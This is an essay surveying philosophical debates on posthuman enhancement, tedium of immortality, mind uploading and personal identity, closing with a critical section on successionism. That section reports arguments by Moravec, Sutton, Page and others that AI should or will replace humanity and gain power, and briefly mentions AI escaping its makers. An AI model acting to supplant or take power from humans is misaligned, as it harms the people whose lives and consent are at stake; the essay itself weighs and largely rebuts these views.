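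The commission's remarks on disability depend less on faith. The theologians argued that dependence and vulnerability are part of every human life, and that disabled people challenge a culture that discards the weak. Transhumanists can reply that wanting better capacities doesn't imply that people with fewer of them matter less, and Bostrom distinguished how well a life goes from the moral status of the person living it. But one of his examples supports the theologians. Many able-bodied people think that life as a paraplegic would not be worth living, but most people who become paraplegic find that it is. Bostrom used this to show that people judge a life better by experiencing it than by imagining it. It also suggests that losing a major capacity harms people less than outsiders expect, and that gaining one might likewise help people less than they hope.

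Pope Leo XIV approved the commission's document for publication and soon afterwards wrote an encyclical, a papal letter with much greater authority. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), its subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on workers and capital that founded modern Catholic social teaching. By choosing that date, he placed AI alongside the Industrial Revolution as a challenge to human dignity and work.

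### What a posthuman might leave behind

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement but opposes the radical kind. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argued that some experiences are valuable for members of one species but not for members of another. A person who becomes posthuman may therefore gain things that posthumans value but lose much of what made her human life worth living. That would be a bad exchange by her human standards, which are the only ones she has when she decides.

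If someone who loves running marathons with her friends could run for a week without tiring, 26 miles would be no challenge, and her friends would be too slow to run with. She might find new sports and companions and be very happy with them, but that isn't what she wanted when she trained through the winter.

Bostrom considered a similar objection, that it would be no better for a human to become posthuman than for a clover to turn into a rhododendron. He replied that people, unlike plants, have interests beyond flourishing as members of their kind, and can want to become something else. He also doubted that greater abilities spoil simple pleasures, since someone who learns to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song. And children lose interest in their toys and outgrow some of their friends, but nobody thinks it is bad for them to grow up.

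Growing up is a good comparison for the size of the change but a poorer one for what people would give up. Unlike a four-year-old, an adult has a marriage, a career and a considered view of what matters, and can reasonably prefer to keep them even if something better is available. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this kind of conservatism, arguing that we have reason to preserve a valuable thing because it exists and not only because of how much value it contains. If he was right, a preference for the status quo needn't be a bias.

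Bostrom can accept much of this because he claimed only that becoming posthuman *could* be good for most people. It would be best for those who could change slowly, keep their old abilities and have their friends change with them. Agar has difficulty saying where they should stop if every step is moderate and each new self is glad to have taken the last one.

### The tedium of immortality

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that an endless life would eventually become unbearable. His 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case" takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek, who also wrote *R.U.R.* An elixir has kept the play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, at the age of 42 for three hundred years. She is bored and cold, and nothing matters to her any more. In the end she refuses another dose and dies.

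Williams argued that people have a reason to go on living because of what he called categorical desires, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up. A desire for food gives no such reason, since it matters only to someone who is going to be alive anyway. If Elina's character stays the same forever, she will eventually have done everything that could mean anything to a person like her, and her categorical desires will run out. If her character keeps changing so that she always has new ones, it is unclear why she should care now about a distant future enjoyed by someone with quite different concerns.

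The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that some pleasures are repeatable. People want to eat good meals and listen to favourite pieces of music more than once, and such pleasures stay fresh if people space them out. It is less clear that they could give someone a reason to live for ever. Bostrom agreed that a very long life would need continued mental growth to avoid becoming static, and thought that better cognition would supply new interests. People would then keep changing, as Williams feared, but gradual change is less threatening. Few adults at 50 regret that their desires have changed since they were 15, and most 15-year-olds still have reason to care about being 50.

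The simplest reply is that Williams was discussing a life that never ends. Bostrom pointed out that someone with a posthuman healthspan could still choose when to die. Even if boredom is certain after ten thousand years, that is no reason to refuse the first five hundred. Williams didn't think his argument was a reason for anyone to die at the usual age.

Kass's council also discussed long life in its 2003 report *Beyond Therapy*, and came close to applying a reversal test to its own argument. The council suggested that life might lose some of its worth if its end were out of sight. It then asked whether lives had already become too long, since American life expectancy rose by about thirty years in the twentieth century. The council said it would not want to reverse that rise, but it also denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord complained that the council dropped the question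 just when it needed to answer it.

### Purpose when no problem needs us

In his 2008 essay, Bostrom answered the worry that posthumans would find everything too easy by saying they could take on harder problems. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he considered a world where that answer fails because machines have solved the harder problems too. The book is written as a series of lectures by a fictional version of Bostrom, interspersed with students' conversations and a fable about a fox.

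He distinguished two ways of becoming redundant. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the paid work, and people fill their time with hobbies, sport and family life. In *deep redundancy*, many of those activities lose their practical point too. Nobody needs to exercise if a drug keeps them fit, or to study if a device can put knowledge straight into their brain. A machine that knows a woman's taste better than she does will choose her clothes, and another may look after her children better than she can. She can still do these things herself, but only by choosing a worse method.

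Bostrom thought that life could still contain a great deal of value. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now, and have richer experiences of beauty and understanding. They could do things for their own sake. They could also create purposes for themselves, as golfers do. A golfer could get the ball into the hole more easily by carrying it there, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Other people might also want something that only a particular person can give them, as when someone wants a friend, and not a machine, to come to his wedding.

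This also complicates Williams's argument about boredom. In such a world, anyone could adjust their brain to stop feeling bored, but we could still ask whether their life was interesting. A man who is forever fascinated by counting blades of grass isn't bored, but he may still be missing something. If he is, people who enjoy an endless life may be missing something too, and their enjoyment wouldn't settle whether their lives are interesting.

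Bostrom conceded that some kinds of purpose would become rarer, especially the kind that comes from preventing a real disaster or relieving real suffering. That would be a loss for many people, but it is hardly a reason to leave the problems unsolved, since it would be strange to preserve disease so that doctors could feel useful. Retirement gives only a rough idea of how people might cope. Plenty of retired people live well with few duties, but some are still needed. A grandmother who looks after her grandchildren while their parents work knows that somebody would have to find a babysitter if she stopped.

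## Would an enhanced or uploaded person still be the same person?

Most people who want a posthuman life want it for themselves, so they care whether they would survive the change. Survival requires *numerical* identity, which means being one and the same thing. Resemblance is not enough, since identical twins may be alike in every way and still be two people. Nor is it necessary, since a woman of 80 may have almost nothing in common with the six-year-old she once was.

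According to bodily theories of identity, a person survives as long as a particular living body or brain does. According to psychological theories, which go back to John Locke in the seventeenth century, a person survives as long as later mental states grow out of earlier ones through memory, intention and character. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should care about having strong psychological links to someone in the future, not about whether that someone is strictly the same person.

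Philosophers are divided. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, cited a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17% a bodily one. Asked about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter, 38% leaned towards saying that the traveller survives and 31% that the traveller dies. When the 2020 edition asked about uploading itself, about 54% leaned towards saying that the person dies and 28% that the person survives.

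### Surviving enhancement

Bostrom thought a longer healthy life was the enhancement easiest to reconcile with remaining the same person. Before an overnight treatment to switch off ageing in his cells, he might worry that he wouldn't wake up if it failed, but not if it worked. A pardon may give a condemned prisoner who expects to die tomorrow another 40 years, multiplying his remaining life by more than 14,000, but nobody thinks it replaces him with someone else.

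Greater intelligence or new emotions could change a person much more. Bostrom thought the case for survival was strongest if:

- the change adds or improves capacities without removing old ones;
- it happens gradually, over a long period;
- the person chooses each step freely and competently;
- the new capacities still leave room to use the old ones from time to time;
- the person keeps her memories and many of her basic desires;
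- she keeps many of her relationships;
- the change fits her own understanding of her life.

He didn't think every condition had to hold. Migrants and religious converts fail several of them, and he saw no reason to judge technology by a stricter standard.

Some of the conditions on the list go beyond numerical identity and protect what philosophers call narrative identity, a person's sense of who she is and how her life fits together. A woman whose government enhanced her by force would have good reason to complain, but only because she would still be the same person who was wronged.

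Bostrom mainly compared enhancement to growing up. An adult has far greater abilities than she had as a baby and has lost a few, such as the ability to pick up any language without an accent. If she survived childhood under a given theory of identity, she should also survive an enhancement that changes her no more than childhood did. If the theory is so strict that she didn't survive childhood, then failing to survive in that sense is nothing to fear. The argument is good for changes of that size. It gives less reason to think a person would survive becoming superintelligent, which would be a far greater change.

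The bioethicist Walter Glannon argued in 2002 that living for 200 years or more would be undesirable because no one could remain the same person for that long. He assumed that we have a selfish reason to care about our future only where memories and intentions link it to the present, and thought such links couldn't stretch across two centuries. Bostrom replied that he could easily think of projects that would take him hundreds of years, that old people often remember their youth well, and that better memory would remove the problem. Glannon's argument would also imply that it is undesirable for a toddler to grow up, since adults don't remember being toddlers and toddlers don't plan for middle age.

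Another reply draws on a puzzle from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. A general remembers being a young officer, and the officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. If survival requires direct memory, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general isn't the boy, which is absurd. Many psychological theorists therefore require only an unbroken chain of overlapping memories and intentions, which could run for a thousand years. Glannon could answer that he was discussing concern for one's future self, and that I might have little reason to make sacrifices for a person very far along the chain, even if that person is me.

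Vinge had a similar worry, but his didn't depend on anyone forgetting. He thought that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To live indefinitely it would have to grow, and he wondered how much kinship the enlarged mind could feel with the one it grew from. Nothing of the original would be lost, so a psychological theorist can say that the original has survived. But the later mind might regard its whole human life as no more important than an afternoon at primary school seems to most of us. Someone who wants to see the year 10,000 would get her wish, but someone who hopes that the people and causes she loves now will always matter to her might not.

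### What uploading would involve

Uploading is a harder case because nothing of the original brain need remain. The usual proposal has four steps:

1. *Scan.* Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
2. *Map.* Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. People correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram called a connectome.
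3. *Model.* Researchers write equations for the behaviour of each neuron and synapse. The map doesn't supply all the numbers, so they also need recordings from living brains.
4. *Run.* A computer works through the equations while a robotic or simulated body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a computer model of a brain an emulation only if it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, whereas a simulation only has to match the behaviour. For example, a language model trained on a woman's diary could imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

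Brain mapping has gone furthest in insects. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work, describes the largest whole-brain map so far, which was published in September 2026.

| Nervous tissue | Neurons | Share of the brain | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All | 1986 |
| Fruit fly larva | About 3,000 | All | 2023 |
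| Adult female fruit fly | About 140,000 | All | 2024 |
| Adult male fruit fly, with nerve cord | 166,700 | All | 2026 |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | About 120,000 | 0.2% | 2025 |
| Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | About 16,000 | 0.00007% | 2024 |

By the time of the 2025 report, people had fully checked only 104 neurons in the human sample. A whole human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many as the male fly's nervous system. The fly map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing much of the tracing. At that rate per neuron, a human brain would take more than 20 million years of labour, so mapping one depends on automating nearly all the checking. The images of a whole human brain would alone fill at least two billion terabytes. The fly team's next targets are young zebrafish and *Danionella*, another small fish, according to Live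 Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

Simulating a brain from a map of its wiring is harder than making the map. In March 2026 the American company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Its chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly. Eon Systems' later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a much more modest result. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections. A few of its output neurons steer a ready-made virtual body, which another program had already trained to walk like a fly. The fly's vision hardly affects what it does. The model also largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

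*No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a rebuttal from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, argues that the body attached to the model was so capable that it could make even the output of a random-number generator look like the behaviour of a fly. It adds that a model without a particular individual's memories or connection strengths is generic and therefore not an upload. The second objection matters more to anyone hoping to survive through uploading, because a generic model of a human brain could run perfectly without preserving any particular person.

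No one knows how much detail a faithful copy needs. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect, but reveal little about the molecules that set the strength of a synapse. As of 2025, no one had recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, so researchers can't yet check a model fully against the living original. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. Such a model could predict brain recordings without working as a brain does, in which case it would be a simulation.

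### Would an upload be conscious?

Even if engineers solve all these problems, the upload might have no experiences, and few people would call that survival. A conscious upload could still be a new person, so consciousness and identity are separate conditions for survival.

Chalmers argued that a good enough upload would be conscious. His argument relies on gradual replacement, which Moravec had imagined in *Mind Children*. In Moravec's version, a robot surgeon operates on an awake patient. It scans a thin layer of brain, writes a program that does the same job, and lets the patient press a button to switch between the two. When the patient can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. Chalmers's version uses tiny machines that each learn to imitate one neuron and then take its place.

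If each replacement works exactly like the original neuron, the patient's behaviour never changes. Her consciousness must then vanish suddenly, fade slowly or remain. A sudden end would mean that one neuron made the difference between a full mental life and none, which is hard to believe. If her consciousness faded, at some stage she would, for example, see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that the sunset was as red as ever. Chalmers found it implausible that someone who reasons normally could be so wrong about her own experience. He concluded that consciousness would remain, and that it depends on how a system is organised, not what it is made of.

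The argument's weak point is its reliance on the patient's testimony. It stipulates that her behaviour doesn't change, so she would say she felt fine whatever had happened to her. The American philosopher John Searle described a patient who is going blind during such an operation and tries to say so, but hears his own voice report that he can see a red object. Some real patients with damage to the visual cortex are also badly wrong about their experience, insisting that they can see when they are blind. Chalmers can reply that brain damage has impaired their reasoning, whereas his patient's reasoning works perfectly. His argument is therefore plausible but not a proof.

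The American philosopher Susan Schneider rejects uploading more firmly. "You wouldn't be conscious, and it wouldn't be you," she told Nautilus, calling uploading suicide. She was more cautious about consciousness in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You* published in Nautilus. She wrote that if AI can't be conscious, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with microchips would end a person's conscious life. This conditional claim is easier to defend, because nobody has found anything about neurons that silicon couldn't reproduce. Chalmers pointed out that we don't know how neurons produce consciousness either.

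Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) extends Chalmers's view that consciousness depends on causal organisation. A software copy of a man named Paul Durham counts to ten while the computer calculates the moments of his experience in scrambled order, and he notices nothing odd. The scene's premise is that consciousness depends only on the pattern of the computation. Readers who find it absurd may think that the order of causes matters too, which is compatible with Chalmers's view.

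### Replacing a brain bit by bit

Chalmers used the same operation to argue that the patient would remain the same person. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon each month for 100 months. Call him Dave₀ at the start and Dave₁ after a month. Losing 1% of his brain to a perfect substitute surely doesn't kill him, so

Dave₁ = Dave₀, Dave₂ = Dave₁, … , Dave₁₀₀ = Dave₉₉

and therefore Dave₁₀₀ = Dave₀. The man with the silicon brain is Dave.

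Arguments of this form can fail, since losing all his hair makes a man bald even though losing any one hair doesn't. Dave may likewise survive to a lesser and lesser degree, with no exact moment of death. Chalmers answered that our brains replace their matter all the time, and if that doesn't gradually kill us, it is unclear why replacement with silicon should. A bodily theorist can reply that a living body turns new matter into more of itself, whereas a chip stays a chip, so after 100 months no living brain is left. This reply has no force on a psychological theory, because Dave's memories, plans and stream of experience continue without a break.

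Chalmers was reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and certain that it is the safest method. Wiley and Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, argued in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) that it is no safer for identity than scanning a brain and starting a copy. Thomas Hobbes's version of the ship of Theseus puzzle supports their doubt. If sailors replace a ship's planks one by one, it seems to remain the same ship, but if someone reassembles the old planks, there are two candidates for the original. Similarly, if Dave's surgeons kept his neurons alive and rebuilt his brain from them, the silicon Dave would have a rival with a very strong claim to be Dave.

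### Copying a brain and destroying the original

Scanning a brain without destroying it is well beyond current technology, but imagining it helps to test whether a person would survive destructive uploading. Suppose a harmless scan of Dave produces an upload, DigiDave, while the biological man, BioDave, survives. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and should keep his house and his friends. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

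One answer is that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely. If Dave is uploaded, BioDave, the biological original, is Dave as long as he exists, and DigiDave, the digital copy, is Dave only if BioDave doesn't exist. On this view, though, whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to someone else, perhaps in another building.

Chalmers also gave an argument that a person could survive destructive uploading. If Dave survives an upload that takes 100 months, he should survive one that takes a few hours, and then one that takes minutes or seconds. At the limit, the machine replaces his whole brain at once, which is the destructive method. An opponent can reply that the intermediate stages carried his identity from one system to the next, and that instant uploading has no such stages. Chalmers leaned towards optimism but wrote that he would hesitate before going through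 with it.

In Greg Egan's story "Learning to Be Me" (1990), each person has a small computer called the jewel in their skull from infancy, and a "teacher" keeps adjusting it until it matches the brain's every response. In early adulthood, almost everyone hesitates a little, then has the brain removed so that the jewel can take control. Shortly before his operation, the narrator finds that his body has stopped obeying him. The teacher has failed, his thoughts no longer match the brain's, and he realises that he has been the jewel all along. Surgeons then destroy the brain, and he takes over its life without telling anyone.

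The story assumes the jewel is conscious, so two minds have shared the skull for years. Despite the long preparation, the brain is copied and then destroyed, not gradually replaced. The fault in the teacher only reveals the second mind to the reader. Even when the teacher works properly, the operation destroys a brain, and nobody, including the jewel, has any reason to notice a death.

The *Black Mirror* episode "San Junipero" (2016) treats uploaded people as the same people they were before. Two women, Yorkie and Kelly, fall in love while visiting a simulated seaside town, and they move there permanently when they die. The living visitors are clearly themselves, and the permanent residents look and talk just as they did before, so viewers tend to see one continuous life. But only the visitors still have living brains. The episode ends with a robot arm tending racks of small flashing lights,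 which is equally consistent with the women having survived and with convincing copies having replaced them.

### Two copies at once

Suppose the scanner destroys Dave's brain, and technicians then start two uploads, A and B, from the same file. Both remember his childhood and both expect to sleep in his bed. They can't both be Dave. If A and Dave are one and the same person, and so are B and Dave, then A and B are one and the same person too:

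if A = Dave and B = Dave, then A = B

But A and B are in different rooms having different thoughts, and if someone deletes A, B carries on. So A isn't B, and at most one of them is Dave. Since they are exactly alike at the start, nothing could make A Dave rather than B, and the natural conclusion is that neither is Dave.

That also seems to undermine the claim that a person survives a single upload. If the technicians had started only A, an optimist would say that Dave had survived. It would be strange if he died because somebody in the next room started a second copy. The American philosopher David Lewis avoided this problem by claiming that two people had shared one body all along, until the scan. His account is logically consistent, but it implies that "Dave" was the name of two men.

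Parfit argued that a person can have what matters in survival without identity. He discussed a person whose brain hemispheres go into two different bodies, each of which wakes up with the person's memories. The original is identical to neither, but has with each of them everything that makes ordinary survival worth having, so dividing isn't nearly as bad as dying. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argued that uploading preserves the *type* but not the *token*, the particular individual, as a novel survives the loss of one printed copy. Walker thought uploading might still be worthwhile. A widow who wanted her husband back, and not another instance of him, might disagree.

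Schneider drew a harsher conclusion from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* (2005). Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain condition, pays a company to move his mind into an android body. After the scan, he finds that he is still in his old body and still likely to die, and a legal agreement now sends him to live on the Moon while the android takes over his property. For Schneider, this refutes the view that a person is just a pattern, because two beings have the pattern and only one of them can be Jake. She thought that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, which would rule out surviving an upload.

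The scene gets much of its force from following the man in the scanner. The android also remembers lying down there, and from its point of view the transfer worked. The story shows that buying a copy won't cure the buyer's illness, but not that continuity in space is what matters, since Parfit would say that each Jake has good reason to care about what the original cared about.

*Black Mirror*'s "White Christmas" (2014) explores how people should treat a copy of a mind. A woman named Greta pays for a digital copy of her mind to run her house. The copy believes that she is Greta and refuses, so a technician speeds up her experience of time. She endures months of empty solitude in a few moments, until she begs for something to do. The episode portrays the copy as conscious. If she is, this treatment is cruel whether or not she is the same person as Greta.

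*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* uses Parfit's view to challenge people who hope to live forever. Their wish to be there in the future makes sense only if identity is the deep and important fact that most people take it to be. But their confidence that uploading would work relies on the idea that identity is only a matter of patterns. That is close to the view of Parfit, who thought that the kind of personal survival they want isn't what matters. They can avoid the conflict by wanting something else, for example that their memories and projects continue in somebody, which is reasonable but closer to what parents and teachers hope for than to immortality.

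### Choices people can make already

Someone who pays for cryonic storage can leave instructions about whether their brain should be revived or scanned. Chalmers compared revival to waking from a long coma, which most theories would count as survival. Scanning the brain and running the result on a computer is destructive uploading after a delay. A person who doubts that they would survive uploading should therefore ask to wait for revival, even if scanning becomes possible much sooner. Nobody yet knows whether frozen brains keep enough information for revival or uploading.

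Most people leave only records, but Chalmers thought that a superintelligent AI might one day rebuild a person from videos, writings, medical scans and other people's memories. As with the language model trained on a diary, many different minds could have left the same records, and the AI would have to guess at a childhood that went unrecorded. Chalmers himself planned to write about uploading in the hope that our successors would reconstruct him, if only to prove him wrong.

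## Should machines succeed humanity?

Some writers think the future could go well even if no humans survive, provided that better minds take our place. *Successionism* is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for artificial minds to replace humans as the leading form of intelligence. Some successionists expect humans to live on in comfort, while Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes others who would hand over the world even if people then died out.

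Successionists make three claims that are easy to run together:

- Succession is inevitable.
- Succession would be good if the successors had valuable lives.
- Preferring humans to machines is a prejudice.

The claim that machines will inevitably succeed humanity is only a forecast, and someone can accept it with dread, as Samuel Butler did. Only the other claims give anyone a reason to welcome the change. A successionist may still fear losing control of AI by accident, because a machine that escaped its makers might be a poor successor.

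### Bernal's zoo and Moravec's children

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, J. D. Bernal expected some people to exchange their bodies for machinery and others to refuse. He put the chance of this scheme or something like it at about even, and said it would create "virtually a new species or several new species". He thought that if both kinds had to share one planet, the mechanised people might reduce the numbers of the others in self-defence. But the mechanised people could move into space and leave the Earth to the others, perhaps as a human zoo so well managed that its inhabitants never noticed they were being watched.

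Hans Moravec, unlike Bernal, envisioned successors that need not ever have been human. In *Mind Children* (1988), he foresaw a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He argued that people increasingly pass on knowledge through culture rather than genes, so machines that inherit our culture would be our descendants in the way that counts. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He also suggested making some tame superintelligences to look after us for a while, as grown children look after elderly parents. In an interview with the writer Charles Platt, he asked whether anyone really wanted thousands more years of the same human soap opera.

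The AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls his outlook *cosmism*, after a Russian movement. Its nineteenth-century founder, Nikolai Fyodorov, wanted science to resurrect all the dead and settle them on other worlds, as the physicist Richard Jones recounts in *Transhumanism has never been modern*. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), Goertzel looks forward to sentient AI and to indefinite lifespans for people who choose to upload their minds. He names joy, growth and choice as basic values. Growth and choice could conflict, for example if an expanding machine civilisation wanted the land and energy of people who had chosen to stay as they were. Another AI researcher, Hugo de Garis, used "Cosmists" for people who would build godlike machines despite the danger to humanity, and predicted that their war with the "Terrans", who opposed them, would kill billions.

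### Sutton's four steps

The most eminent scientist now defending succession is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
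2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The steps are plausible but not certain. Countries have avoided some technologies without a common government. For example, nobody is known to have cloned a human being. The cleverest people seldom rule other people, but humans do rule chimpanzees, which may be the better comparison for a superintelligence. Even if all four steps hold, they don't show that machines will replace us, because Sutton expects power to pass either to AI or to people whom AI has augmented.

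Sutton also thinks people should be proud of the change. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, life and designed things. Parents can make an intelligent child without understanding intelligence, but a designer can understand a mind and improve it. This fits today's AI poorly, since developers only partly understand the models they train. He thinks we can choose whether to celebrate AIs as offspring or recoil from them as strangers. The abstract of his February 2026 UCLA talk, *The future of AI*, urges people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he told an audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good". In the interview with Patel, however, he acknowledged that some kinds of succession would be bad.

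Daniel Faggella, an American podcaster, asks AI researchers and policymakers how to define and create a "worthy successor" in the series that includes *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. He means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new powers, which he calls *potentia*. He favours international coordination so that companies don't rush into building an unworthy successor.

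### Page, Musk and "speciesism"

In April 2026 Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI about an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's claim that Page had predicted an AI utopia in 2015 and called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. According to Musk's testimony in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that it would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived.

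Musk has told this story often, and it helps his case by presenting OpenAI as a defence of humanity that others betrayed. But the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue that year, confirmed part of it in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). He wrote that Page used the insult and regarded digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Tegmark's account doesn't include the remark about extinction, so the evidence for that remark is much weaker.

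Musk now sounds closer to Page. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects alarmed reactions, including one from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk didn't say what would happen to the bootloader, so he may still expect people to survive. Later that week, he wrote that cruelty to something that believes it is in pain "is not ok" (Novak, 2026, *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*).

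The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous by arguing that an animal's suffering matters as much as similar suffering in a human. The same principle would cover an AI that could suffer, but it would still cover people, so the arrival of other minds would not justify discarding eight billion humans. It therefore supports rights for conscious machines much better than it supports replacing humanity with them. Sutton has also made this narrower case, arguing that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

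Bernard Williams thought that people need not apologize for preferring humans. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", he imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. If a person agreed with the aliens, he thought, the right question was whose side that person was on. A successionist can answer that racists also appeal to loyalty. Williams thought the cases differed, because racists usually feel they have to invent some inferiority in their victims, whereas people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason for helping someone.

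### What the successors might lack

Even if machine succession is inevitable, it could still be bad. Patel told Sutton that a Russian who wanted change under the tsar should have asked what kind of change before supporting the Bolsheviks. He added that regarding AIs as part of humanity wouldn't settle the matter, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton replied that most people have never had any say over nuclear weapons or even their own governments, and that the world is bad enough for him to be open to change. He also warned against feeling "entitlement" to a future that goes our way because we were here first. That may be a good reason for modesty, but having little control over the future is no reason to give up the control we do have.

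Jones objects to the belief in inevitability itself. He traces it through Marx to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into three predetermined ages. He fears that people who think progress is guaranteed will stop working for it. Transhumanists who commented on his essay replied that they were making plans, not predictions. Sutton can't make the same defence, because he called all four of his steps "sure to happen".

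A deeper worry is that the successors might have no experiences at all. Nick Bostrom compared such a future to a Disneyland without children, with economic and technological marvels but nobody to enjoy them. David Chalmers's argument that an uploaded brain would be conscious only partly addresses this worry, because it relies on copying the brain's organisation, and an AI may be organised quite differently. We can't settle the question by asking the machine either, since today's models learned to talk about feelings from human writing.

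Experts mostly think that conscious machines are possible. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed 67 experts, who gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, though many had ties to online communities that take the idea unusually seriously. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), the median AI researcher gave a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience will exist by 2034 and a 70% chance that they will by 2100. These estimates are reasons to take machine welfare seriously, but a 30% chance that no machine will have experiences by 2100 is a very large risk for anyone planning to hand the world over to machines before then.

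A conscious successor might still live a monotonous or miserable life, so consciousness alone wouldn't be enough to make it a good replacement for humanity. Vinge thought extinction might not be the most frightening outcome. He imagined minds about as capable as ours serving as parts of larger ones. Some would do nothing but process signals, and others would be so single-minded that we would put them in a mental hospital.

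Some successionists measure value by a quantity such as complexity or entropy to try to avoid relying on human tastes. In the discussion of *Alignment and succession*, one reader pointed out that a cloud of gas or a giant table of random numbers could then score higher than any civilisation. Faggella avoids this by making consciousness a condition of worthiness, but there is no reliable test for consciousness yet. Competition wouldn't be one, because it favours minds that are good at competing, whether or not their lives are worth living.

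### The people already here

Suppose that the machines would be conscious and happy. Ten billion people have lives worth 50 units each, and a trillion digital minds could have lives worth 100 each:

10 billion × 50 = 500 billion

1 trillion × 100 = 100 trillion

The total view in ethics ranks futures by the sum of well-being in them, and by that measure the machines' future is 200 times better. Many philosophers reject this way of counting because a stranger's happiness doesn't compensate a person who loses her life. Nobody is wronged when a digital mind is never created, whereas people alive now have plans, families and a claim not to be harmed.

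Successionists can reply that nobody has to die early. Every generation gives way to another, and humans could have fewer and fewer children while machines took over, much as Moravec imagined humanity retiring in comfort. That would answer the objection if everyone agreed, but many people want grandchildren. Someone would have to prevent them from having descendants or leave those descendants room to live.

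The comparison with children also fails on consent. Parents usually choose to have a child, but a few thousand engineers would be choosing successors for everyone else. Sutton accepts that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", which is a large concession. If billions of people refused, a voluntary succession would have to stop or bypass them, but according to the first step of his argument, nobody is in a position to make it do either. He could reply that no earlier generation consented to modernity, but the people who built the railways weren't proposing to replace humanity.

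### Sharing the world

The arithmetic above leaves out a future with both machines and humans. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom considered giving 99.99% of all resources to digital minds that turn them into well-being very efficiently, and the remaining 0.01% to humans. On the total view, this is almost as good as giving the machines everything, so anyone who insists on full replacement has to explain why the last 0.01% matters so much. People could still be far richer than they are now, because the machine economy would be so large, and humanity would at least still exist if the machines turned out to feel nothing.

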